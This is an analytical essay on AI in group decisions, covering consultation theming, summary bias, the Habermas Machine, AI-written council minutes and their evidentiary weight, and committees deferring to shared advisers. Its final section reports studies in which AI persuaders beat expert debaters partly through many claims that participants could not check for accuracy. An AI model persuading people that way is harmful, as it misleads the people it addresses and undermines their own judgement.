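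The officials said the tool saved them a lot of time, which they could spend working out what the answers meant for policy. They also hoped to eventually stop checking every answer, which would give Consult's choice of themes more influence.

### One set of comments, four models

A different model would have produced different themes. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 1,260 public comments on a US rule about the food that shops must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food benefit. The models told support from opposition with average accuracy between about 93 and 96 per cent on 150 comments the team had labelled.

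The models organised the arguments very differently. When they could name their own themes, the average number of themes ranged from 137 for Mistral Medium to 237 for GPT-5.4. Even after the team had grouped similar labels together, all four models agreed on the theme of only 1.4 per cent of comments. For 78.3 per cent, they came up with three or four different themes. For instance, a convenience-store worker complained that requiring a minimum number of items on display would make fresh food spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled this "small store burden" and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled it "inventory waste". An official who saw many comments under "small store burden" might exempt small shops, while one who saw many under "inventory waste" might relax the display rule.

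Changing the wording of the prompt made less difference than changing the model. A fixed list of 17 categories, written by nutrition researchers, raised full agreement to 29.9 per cent. Accuracy on themes still ranged from 41 to 70 per cent, and the least accurate model, Mistral Medium, had been the best at telling support from opposition when it used its own themes. An agency that checks only whether its system can tell "for" from "against" could therefore choose the model that is worst at sorting the reasons.

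Najera and colleagues think the fixed list hides disagreement without resolving it, since many comments make several points at once. They suggest running several models and sending the contested comments to a person. In a trial with 40 comments, one human reader changed 21 labels after seeing what the models had written, and 9 of the new labels matched none proposed in the first round. The trial used only one reader and one rather technical rule, so it is hard to know how far this would apply to a more heated subject.

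### Whose views a summary leaves out

A written summary can drop an opinion without a trace, whereas a list of themes at least includes a count. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports tests of 18 models that summarised Americans' written opinions on subjects such as tariffs and tipping. The researchers trained a small model on human ratings and used it to score, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each person's opinion.

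For two of the questions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model gave lower scores to those who answered yes. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.05 to 0.1 on this measure. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, whether or not the people who wrote them considered them unusual. Most models gave these lower scores too, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002.

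The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Someone who wrote that more data on tariffs was needed felt alone, though many others shared that view, while a person who valued tariffs for restarting conversations about race held a rare view but didn't feel unusual. A council that asks its AI clerk to "include minority views" should therefore specify which kind it means. The scores are rough, since the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. The best general-purpose model reached only 0.20.

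In long debates, where a speech falls in the order can also affect how well a summary represents it. For *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), Cunningham, Cross and Greene had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and they compared the reconstruction with the original speech. This method catches errors that ordinary measures miss, such as crediting one member with another's view.

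Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of the people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Two Claude models favoured early speakers, and GPT-5 showed little bias by speaking order. The summaries represented speakers of languages other than English less well, even when the model worked from the official English translation, and represented left-of-centre parties better than others. An instruction to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the order bias. Summarising each speech separately, under headings such as position and proposal, and then combining the results in stages reduced the order bias but did not reliably help speakers of other languages.

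The evidence on whether the order of opinions affects a summary is mixed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists order bias among its findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites it for that, but the first paper's own analysis reports no meaningful effect from rearranging the opinions. Both results could hold if order changes whose opinions are covered without changing the average quality of the summary. Short opinions may also be easier to summarise than a long debate.

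Summaries can soften views as well as omit them. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compares human researchers with GPT-4o, a model that is now old. The researchers found nine themes, three of which were absent from the model's output. They gave more weight to emotional distress and personal circumstances, while the model gave more to systems and procedures. In the same way, a summary for the council could reduce a resident's angry letter about the dock to a concern about maintenance schedules.

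### Writing the text the group votes on

An AI system has the most control over wording when it drafts the proposal itself. The best-known experiment used the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built on Chinchilla, a language model several generations old. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain. Most came from an online recruitment platform, and 200 formed a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the country's population.

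In a typical round, five people each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted many group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system then used these predictions to simulate an election, with a counting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. The participants ranked the statements it showed them and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system revised the text, and they voted again.

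Romer and Rosenthal's setter looks for the most extreme proposal that will pass, whereas the Habermas Machine is designed to find the one that group members will like best. Members could also object and get a new draft, but they still chose only among texts that the system had selected by predicting what they would like.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The human mediators were amateurs, and the comparison covers only first drafts because they had no chance to revise after criticism. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions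 or whether they included the minority view.

Minorities were represented better here than in the large summaries above. They made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. When the team measured where each text lay between agreement and disagreement, the first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, more than the minority's share. However, a group of five in which everyone can criticise the draft is much easier to represent than 1,000 strangers.

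People's own opinions, by contrast, tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. In the first main sample, 22.8 per cent of groups were unanimous on the question before the discussion and 38.6 per cent afterwards. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, but it seemed to rise when a human mediator's statement won. The effect may therefore come from having a mediator, human or machine, draft a shared text.

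Later work has mostly questioned the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of target, training data and counting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they already distrusted AI. The study did not test the quality of AI-written text.

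*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, in the simulated election, the second model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. The system would then cast the wrong simulated vote for them, and they would see only the winning statements.

### Compared with a human clerk

People also select when they summarise. In an ordinary consultation, staff often draw up the themes from a sample of the answers, so a point that appears only outside the sample may have no theme to go under. Consult drew its themes from every answer, and one Scottish official thought it removed the bias of people "projecting your own preconceived ideas". A small town may have nobody to read long submissions, and even the European Commission can struggle. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,322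 submissions on the Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act, describes doing such work by hand as practically unfeasible.

This reply is strong when nobody would otherwise read the submissions. It is harder to assess when a competent clerk would have read them, because the studies of opinion summaries and parliamentary debates scored only machine-written text. They show that models underrepresent some people, but not that a clerk would have done better. The closest to a direct comparison comes from the Habermas Machine's outside judges, who saw no difference between machine-written and human-written statements in whether the minority view was included.

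One advantage of software is that its faults are regular enough to measure. Cunningham and colleagues could find the neglected middle speakers and test a remedy on the same debates, which would be difficult with a clerk who is tired only on some evenings. Bertaglia and colleagues make each label easy to check by attaching a word-for-word quotation from the submission. Their system produced 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 quotations. A reader can use the quotations to confirm that a label has some basis, but would have to go back to the submissions to find a point that was never labelled.

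Another approach picks a few real opinions for the group to read, without rewriting them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways to do this, some of which use a rule called justified representation. If the group has room for seven opinions and at least a seventh of the participants support the same one, the rule requires the final seven to include an opinion that at least one of those participants supports. Two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the rule, and the software can then fill the other five places with any opinions. Stronger versions of the rule are meant to prevent this.

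## Keeping the record when AI writes the minutes

After the council votes, someone has to write down what it decided, and people who weren't in the room will rely on that text. The finance officer pays the rowing club according to the minutes. The club quotes them if the money doesn't arrive, and next year's councillors read them to find out what this year's council promised. The City of Cockburn (2025), in Western Australia, warns the public not to act on anything they hear at a council meeting until they have written advice.

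Minutes also count as evidence. In England and Wales, the Local Government Act 1972 lets a court accept a signed minute of a council meeting without further proof. Anyone who remembers the meeting differently then needs stronger evidence than their own memory. The forged minutes in the newsroom trial worked for a similar reason, since anyone whose text is accepted as the board's record can give orders in the board's name.

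### From the microphone to the signature

AI minutes are made from a recording, which may be incomplete. The City of Perth, also in Western Australia, failed to record parts of its council meeting of 18 November 2025. City of Perth's *Ordinary Council Meeting* (2025) explains that the equipment could not pick up the chamber and the people attending online at the same time. The person running the equipment can notice such a gap during the meeting, but someone reading the minutes probably can't, because a summary of half a discussion can read as smoothly as a summary of all of it.

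Speech recognition software turns the sound into words, using context to guess at whatever is unclear. In *AI Governance Card*, Maryland's guidance for its state agencies, Abiola (2025) expects the most trouble from internal acronyms, accents and punctuation. In one test, a speaker said "Does" and the software wrote "Is". A nonsense word is easy to spot, but if "six hundred" has become "sixteen hundred", only someone who remembers the figure or plays the recording will notice.

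The software also has to work out who said what, by grouping stretches of speech that sound like the same voice and attaching a name to each group. This is harder when people interrupt each other or share a microphone. If the software credits one councillor's declaration of a financial interest to another, the minutes can make a proper vote look improper. The misquoted councillor is the person most likely to object, provided she reads the draft.

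Next, a language model condenses the transcript. It can leave out a condition attached to a grant, or add something that nobody said. People who attended may notice an invented sentence, but they are less likely to notice an omission. Members who were absent can't detect either error without checking the transcript.

The model also pulls out the motions, the votes and a list of actions, and small errors can occur at this step. In May 2026 Cornwall Council resolved that its April minutes "were correctly recorded and that they be signed by the Chairman", according to its *Minutes of the Meeting Held on 21 April 2026* (2026). In the AI-written summary published with the resolution, the minutes are already "signed by the Chairman", so an instruction has become a completed act. That error does no harm, but the same error in a list of actions could present a condition for payment as already met,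 and a club that is paid early has little reason to complain.

A human clerk then edits the draft. Heather Minor, the town clerk of Long View, North Carolina, told Smart Cities Dive that she used to play each recording 15 to 30 seconds at a time and type what she heard, effectively sitting through every meeting twice. The work was tedious, but by the end she knew the meeting very well. A clerk who starts from a finished draft has much less to compare it against when looking for omissions. In Aghion and Tirole's model, her *E* has dropped, so the software determines more of the wording.

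The final step is approval by the body itself. Cornwall's councillors approved their April minutes four weeks after the meeting. By then most members can probably remember their own speeches and the big votes, but not much about the rest of the agenda. Their vote still makes the whole text the official record, whether or not anyone has compared it with the recording.

### How often the software is wrong

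The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it inserted, and *N* the number people spoke. If the software gets 300 words wrong in a 15,000-word meeting, the rate is 2 per cent, which hardly matters when most of those words are "um" and "the". If its only mistake in the same meeting is to drop "not" from "the club will not be paid before June", the rate is below 0.01 per cent, but the transcript reverses a decision. The rate also covers only the transcript, so it doesn't count anything the summary omits or adds.

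A council would learn more from the share of decisions recorded with the right amount, conditions and vote. Even when that share is high, the minutes need a fair amount of checking. If each decision has a 98 per cent chance of being recorded correctly, and errors are independent, the minutes of a meeting with twelve decisions have a 22 per cent chance of getting at least one decision wrong.

Public bodies have been more willing to publish hours saved than either of these figures. Maryland's card grades each type of error as low, medium or high, but these grades indicate how much users should worry, not measured error rates. It grades problems with foreign languages "low" in one list and "medium" in another. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, wrote in *Transcribing trust* (November 2025) that newer models have made speech recognition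 far more accurate. That improvement is real, but it does not by itself make the summary better.

### Councils try it out

The British government's largest trial of AI note-taking in councils used Minute, a tool from the same in-house team that built Consult. The team chose 25 of the 52 councils that applied for a six-week trial in 2025, and 22 of them went ahead, with more than 400 users. Some users said that Minute halved their note-taking time. One council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90 per cent, depending on the type of meeting. These figures, from the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*, are the users' own estimates, and the association gives no error rate alongside them. Transcribing a meeting cost 50 pence, and the total running cost was under 3 pounds per user per month.

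Most of the recorded problems were practical. Some staff did not know what a browser was. Three councils dropped out, mainly because they had too few people to set up and test the tool, and 41 per cent of those that stayed took more than a month to complete their internal data protection and security checks. Councils that dropped out also complained of limited audio playback. This matters because an editor who can't easily replay a passage has to trust the draft.

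Each of Minute's templates was meant for one type of meeting, but councils borrowed them for others. For example, they used the planning template for any long and complicated discussion. The Local Government Association treats this as healthy flexibility, and for many meetings it may be. But a template supplies the summary's headings, and a point that fits none of them may get little or no space.

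The housing ministry is turning Minute into a permanent service called Local Transcribe, starting with housing officers' case notes. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) names five councils as partners and sets a target of around 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. The ministry intends an officer to review every draft before it enters a case record. It also plans to measure how long officers spend on case notes before they get the tool, so that it doesn't have to rely on users' impressions of the time saved.

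The ministry wants to replace periodic manual reviews for accuracy and bias with continuous automated tests. Software can check every draft, which no team of reviewers could do. However, if another model does the checking, it may miss the same problems as the first, as happened with the two agents in Anthropic's shop. People would still need to check some of the results to find out whether the automated tests are right.

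American town clerks have fewer formal trials but some practical experience. Minor says that AI has spared her "a ton of errors", because she used to transpose numbers when typing, and that the software got every figure right in a recent budget meeting. This is one clerk's opinion of a product she likes, but the old minutes had mistakes too. The founder of the company selling the tool claims it saves about two hours a meeting, which is less than Minor reports. He is also adding a feature that plays the video from the right moment when a reader clicks on a line of the transcript. A councillor who doubts a sentence could then check it in seconds.

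### Mistakes in people's files

The best evidence of harmful errors comes from social work, where the record describes a person and can affect decisions about their care for years. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish local authorities between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that gives advice on social care. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 85 local authorities use AI note-taking tools in social care, and that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have ended up in official records.

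Interviews can show that this kind of error happens, but not how often. The institute also found enthusiasm among social workers, many of whom were saving time, but it called the current approach to evaluation "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. So most of the people who are supposed to know the error rate don't know it.

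A passage reproduced in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers accept full responsibility for what the tools write, but differ widely on how reliable the tools are and on what it means to keep a human in the loop. One social worker might compare each paragraph with her memory of the visit and another might only tidy the grammar, yet both would count as having reviewed the draft. The person a false statement describes is best able to spot it, but may not see the file until much later, if at all.

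Some of these files go to court, and judges rely heavily on such documents when they decide where a child will live. *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning in September that social workers' use of the tools was damaging the integrity of written documents, with "significant risks" for family justice.

In November 2026 the government published its first national guidance on AI in social care in England. The guidance is advisory and highlights a trial in Swindon, where an AI tool cut social workers' administrative time by 63 per cent. News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026) reports that the time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The faster write-up is easy to welcome, but the shorter conversation is harder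 to interpret. It may be shorter because nobody has to stop and take notes, or because the person being assessed now says less. The reported figures don't show which, and even an accurate record would be a poor one if the conversation was too short. The tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English, a benefit that average times don't capture.

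Isabelle Trowler, the Department for Education's chief social worker, said at the launch that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. Organisations would then share some of the burden that the institute found individual social workers had been carrying alone.

### Who may hear the recording

The City of Perth council has argued over whether its members may check AI-assisted minutes against their source. Staff had begun using Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, to help record councillors' engagement sessions and budget workshops. In March 2026 they asked to use it for three committees as well, including the one that reviews the chief executive's performance. They were badly short-staffed. *Staff woes forcing City of Perth to turn to AI* (Palmer, 2026) reports that eight staff in governance and councillor support had left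 since August. The staff promised that the minute-taker would review Copilot's draft before the administration confirmed it.

As a further safeguard, David Goncalves, the deputy lord mayor, wanted councillors to be able to ask for a confidential copy of the audio or transcript to verify the minutes, and wanted the city to keep the recordings, transcripts and notes as records. The council postponed the matter for a month because his amendment had arrived late. The chief executive, Michelle Reynolds, wanted advice on confidentiality and said the plan was to use Copilot only for very high-level minutes, not for transcription.

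When the council returned to the matter on 29 April, staff reported that recordings and transcripts were "working materials", which Western Australia's Local Government Act does not automatically entitle councillors to see. A council resolution can't override the Act, so in their view a vote for access would have been invalid wherever it conflicted with the law. The governance manager said a councillor might have to make a freedom of information request. Goncalves replied that humans must always be able to check the record, since AI can invent things, drop context and credit one person's words to another. Another councillor, Viktor Ko, asked who would be responsible if AI minutes were wrong.

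The council rejected Goncalves's proposal by seven votes to two and the wider use of Copilot by five to four, according to Palmer's *City of Perth knocks back staff plea to use AI* (2026). Bruce Reynolds, the lord mayor, said the council had taken minutes the traditional way for years without a problem.

The staff had a point, because a councillor presumably never had a right to the minute-taker's notebook either. But a notebook contains one person's jottings, whereas a recording can settle an argument about what somebody said. Under the staff's plan, the administration would have had the audio, and members would have been asked to accept minutes they couldn't check against it. That matters most in a committee that judges the chief executive, because the chief executive's own administration would be holding the recording. After the two votes, the staff still had their workload and Goncalves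 didn't have the recordings he wanted.

In some councils, members may not get a vote on whether to adopt an AI tool for writing minutes. Open Council Network's *Deployment of Meeting Minutes Assistant* (2026) lists a January decision by one council's director of strategy and innovation to authorise the purchase of such a tool.

### Why some boards want less on paper

Company lawyers tend to worry that an AI record will be too complete. ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* summarises advice that lawyers gave the New York Times. Their first concern is that sharing notes from an AI tool could forfeit privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential exchanges with a lawyer out of court. Their second is discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit can demand the other's documents. Software records jokes, mistakes and offhand remarks that a human secretary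 would leave out, and an opponent may obtain them.

A 2025 formal opinion from the New York City Bar Association was more measured, telling lawyers to consider whether using AI to record, transcribe and summarise is prudent, and to advise clients of the disadvantages. Court rulings give only indirect help so far. None of the following three cases was about the minutes of a meeting. In February 2026 a federal court in New York found that AI-created documents an executive had sent to his lawyer were not privileged. Federal judges in Detroit and Colorado protected AI material belonging to people representing themselves.

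Doug Raymond, a partner at the law firm Faegre Drinker, said that minutes should be accurate but should also have "the emphasis that the board would like". Good company secretaries write them this way. Minutes have always been selective, and boards have legitimate reasons to keep them short, because directors may stop thinking aloud if they expect to read every half-formed thought in a lawsuit. But the board's preferred emphasis may not suit a shareholder who wants to know whether anyone objected. A human minute-taker can be questioned later about what they chose to emphasize, while an AI clerk's emphasis comes partly from a prompt and partly from the vendor's training.

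The case for a fuller record is much stronger for public bodies. In 2017, Perth's council refused to put recordings of its committee meetings online. Jemma Green, a councillor, pointed out that the meetings began around 4pm, when many people are at work, and that attending in person did not work for people overseas or with a disability. The chief executive had advised that uploading the recordings would take only a few minutes of staff time and cost nothing extra, according to Perth Voice Interactive's *Council blocks recordings* (2017). Gosnells, another city in the same state, livestreams its council meetings, publishes the recordings and keeps them as official records under a policy set out in its *Council Meetings*.

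AI can make such recordings easier to search and follow without producing the official text. Glen Innes Severn Council in New South Wales publishes its meetings with automatic subtitles and tells viewers to use them only as a guide (*Ordinary Council Meeting*, 2026). A mistake in the subtitles matters much less when the viewer can hear the speaker.

Making AI transcripts public also has a drawback. Maryland treats them as public records that anyone can ask to see, so Abiola advises agencies to decide for each meeting whether to record it, and never to record confidential meetings. If officials respond by holding awkward discussions where they won't be recorded, the public may get a complete record of only the less important discussions.

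### Proving the record wrong

An error in AI minutes may come to light only months or years later, in a dispute. Mondaq's *AI Transcription* points out that the AI record may by then be the only one left, which makes it difficult to disprove. In Britain, sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted on the basis of faulty records from the Post Office's Horizon computer system, which they had struggled to disprove.

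The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it liable, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Many insisted that the figures were wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical evidence that could have shown why. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly created false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by legislation in 2024.

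The law of evidence made the subpostmasters' position worse. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 originally required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer was working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this too burdensome, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant who raises a real doubt can still force the prosecution to prove that the system was reliable, but to raise that doubt she needs to know something about how a system belonging to the other side works.

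From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on changing how criminal courts treat material generated by software. This was a step towards reform, but it left the presumption in place.

That presumption fits AI minutes badly. A working speed camera is normally right, but a language model can run as its makers intended and still record a statement that nobody made, so showing that it had no fault does little to show that the minutes are accurate. The presumption may not even come up in a dispute over minutes, because the court will see minutes signed by the chair and not the output of a computer. If the rowing club's treasurer remembers the council promising 1,800 dollars and the minutes give 1,200, she needs the recording. But a council that classes recordings as working materials may have refused her a copy, or deleted the file once the members approved the minutes.

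## Advising: how far recommendations move a group

The grants officer's advice about the dock goes to the council in a paper that every member can read. An AI adviser could write that paper, but it could also answer each member privately before the meeting, or advise only the chair, who would decide how much to pass on. How the advice reaches members matters because a majority vote improves on one person's judgement only when the members bring some knowledge of their own to it.

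### Nine members and one adviser

Suppose nine members vote on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a builder can finish a job within budget. Each member is right 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever *k*, the number of members who are right, is at least five:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{\,9-k} \approx 0.73$$

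The group is therefore right 73 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 60 per cent of the time. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters are independent and more often right than wrong, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows.

Suppose all nine members now have an AI adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time. Each has good reason to follow it, since members are right only 60 per cent of the time on their own. But if they all do, the group is also right 70 per cent of the time and the vote adds nothing. The group is then less accurate than it was without the adviser, even though each member is more accurate, because it no longer uses what the members knew.

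The adviser does help if only a few members follow it and the rest use their own judgement:

| Members who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% |
| 1 | 75.7% |
| 2 | 75.9% |
| 3 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 71.6% |
| 5 or more | 70.0% |

If only the chair receives the advice, the result is the same as when one member follows it, as long as the chair has a single vote and doesn't influence anyone else. If four colleagues always vote with the chair, accuracy drops to 70 per cent, and they may not know that they are following software's advice.

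Private advice can have the same effect as a shared paper. If all nine members consult the same system at home, the group's accuracy is back at 70 per cent, and members may mistake their agreement at the meeting for nine separate opinions. Nine different advisers with independent mistakes would raise the group's accuracy to 90 per cent, but rival products probably share many of their mistakes.

The group is right most often, about 78 per cent of the time, when the members make up their own minds first and the adviser decides only the votes that split five to four. The adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, which makes its advice about as reliable as two members who agree. That is enough to overturn a majority of one but not a majority of three.

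A much better adviser reverses the result. Above 73 per cent accuracy, following it beats ignoring it, though combining its advice with the members' knowledge is better still. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, give the accuracy above which even that stops being true, for *n* members who each have accuracy *p* and vote without comparing notes:

$$\bar{q} = \frac{r^{(n+1)/2}}{1 + r^{(n+1)/2}}, \qquad r = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

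For nine members at 60 per cent, this comes to 88 per cent. It takes at least five members to outvote the adviser, and five independent members who agree have odds of about 7.6 to 1 of being right. If the adviser's odds are better than that, its recommendation should prevail over theirs.

The result also reverses when members already make the same mistakes. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can erode or reverse the majority's advantage. Suppose that on some questions all nine members rely on the same paper from management and vote the same way. On those questions, the group is only as accurate as a single member. If this happens on more than a quarter of questions, the group's overall accuracy falls below 70 per cent and it would do better to follow the adviser. If members are wrong more often than right, voting makes the group less accurate than a single member. Nine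 independent members who are each right 40 per cent of the time reach the right answer by majority only 27 per cent of the time.

None of this applies when a council must choose between a dock and a playground and the choice depends on what residents value. An adviser can't be 70 per cent accurate about such a choice, and a council that follows the advice anyway adopts someone else's priorities.

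### How committees treat shared advice

Committees follow a shared adviser far more than they should. Kawamura and Vlaseros tested this at the University of Edinburgh, without any AI. Committees of seven or fifteen people guessed which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private hint that was right 65 per cent of the time, and everyone saw a shared hint that was right 70 per cent of the time. Members knew these figures but couldn't talk before voting. If everyone had followed their private hint, the majority would have been right about 80 per cent of the time in committees of seven and 89 per cent in committees of fifteen.

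When a member's own hint disagreed with the shared hint, the member should have followed their own well over 90 per cent of the time. Members did so 35 per cent of the time in committees of seven and 31 per cent in committees of fifteen. As a result, the majority matched the shared hint in 98 per cent of votes in the smaller committees and in all votes in the larger ones. Members saw the right answer after each of 60 rounds, but this barely changed their behaviour.

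The larger committees did significantly worse than similar committees without a shared hint. The smaller ones did about as well as their counterparts, partly because people with only a private hint sometimes voted against it. In a questionnaire, most participants severely underestimated how much accuracy a group gains by combining modest private hints. Unlike these committees, a real one can talk, but it rarely knows how accurate its adviser is.

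*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which discussion did not make groups more sceptical of AI advice. The experiment compared 92 small groups with 93 people working alone. Everyone predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with help from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several US states have used. The groups discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on an answer.

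Groups followed COMPAS's predictions more often than individuals did, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and were no more accurate. However, their accuracy differed less between Black and white defendants, and they were more confident when they overturned a wrong prediction. COMPAS was right in only about 57 per cent of the cases in the pool, so following it more often could hardly have improved accuracy much. A committee with a good modern adviser might gain from following it more often.

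In the chat logs, groups used the program's answer both as a starting point and as a tiebreaker. Breaking ties is the best use of the adviser in the nine-member example, but only because the members have already reached their own views. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ told Birchall that some boards have used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. If the directors had all prepared with the same system, its tiebreaking answer would mostly repeat what they had already heard from it.

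Evidence from real standing teams is rarer. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection teams used an algorithm successfully. It suggests that working in teams may have contributed, but the study could not directly compare teams with individuals.

### An AI system in the discussion

In other experiments, the AI system doesn't know the answer and only tries to improve the discussion. They usually use a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which each member holds part of the information and the group can identify the best option only by pooling it. Groups tend to do badly because they keep discussing what everybody already knows.

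The larger of two recent studies, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), found no improvement in decisions. Its 1,475 participants, in 281 groups, chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Some groups had a human facilitator, some had GPT-4o, some received one message urging them to share information, and some had no help. GPT-4o got people to share more information, mainly by drawing in the least active members, but neither it nor the human facilitators significantly changed the final choice.

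Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with a newer model and a more active facilitator. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. GPT-5 facilitated 92 of the groups, sending its messages to the whole group in 46 and privately to each member in the other 46. The remaining 46 groups had no facilitator. After each message in a discussion, GPT-5 rated how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. If the highest-rated action scored above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 sent a message of that kind.

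With no facilitator, 15 groups (33 per cent) chose the right candidate, compared with 26 groups (57 per cent) with each kind of facilitator. The kind of facilitator did affect the discussion. Groups with a shared facilitator brought out an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups with no facilitator. Groups with private facilitators brought out 1.9, which was not a significant increase. Participants also preferred the shared facilitator, and one complained that the private version "had different responses for every group member".

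The size of the gain depends partly on Córdova and colleagues' decision to count a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Moving from two correct votes to three counted as an improvement, although a majority vote would already have picked the right candidate. The benefit to an ordinary council could therefore be smaller than 24 percentage points. The puzzle was also easier than it could have been, because the members did not all start out favouring the same wrong candidate.

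Real committees also have senior and junior members. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions steered the junior towards a different choice from the seniors. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. In one version, an AI system argued against the majority view at regular intervals. In another, the junior could also send the AI private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own.

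Juniors rated the experience 4.92 on average with the first version, up from 3.79 without AI, and one said that she no longer felt like the only person who stood out. The second version backfired, lowering juniors' sense that they could speak safely from 4.25 to 3.17, because they watched the seniors dismiss the juniors' own ideas. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Neither version changed the final decisions much. An AI devil's advocate may make dissent more comfortable without giving the dissenter any more power, and a chair could point to it as proof that the group had considered the other side.

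### An adviser that argues for one side

The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade people when they try to comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

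AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had picked the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win cash bonuses. After training against the AI system that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters returned and still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

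The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the trained debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. A council could therefore limit its adviser to a page and give members time to check it.

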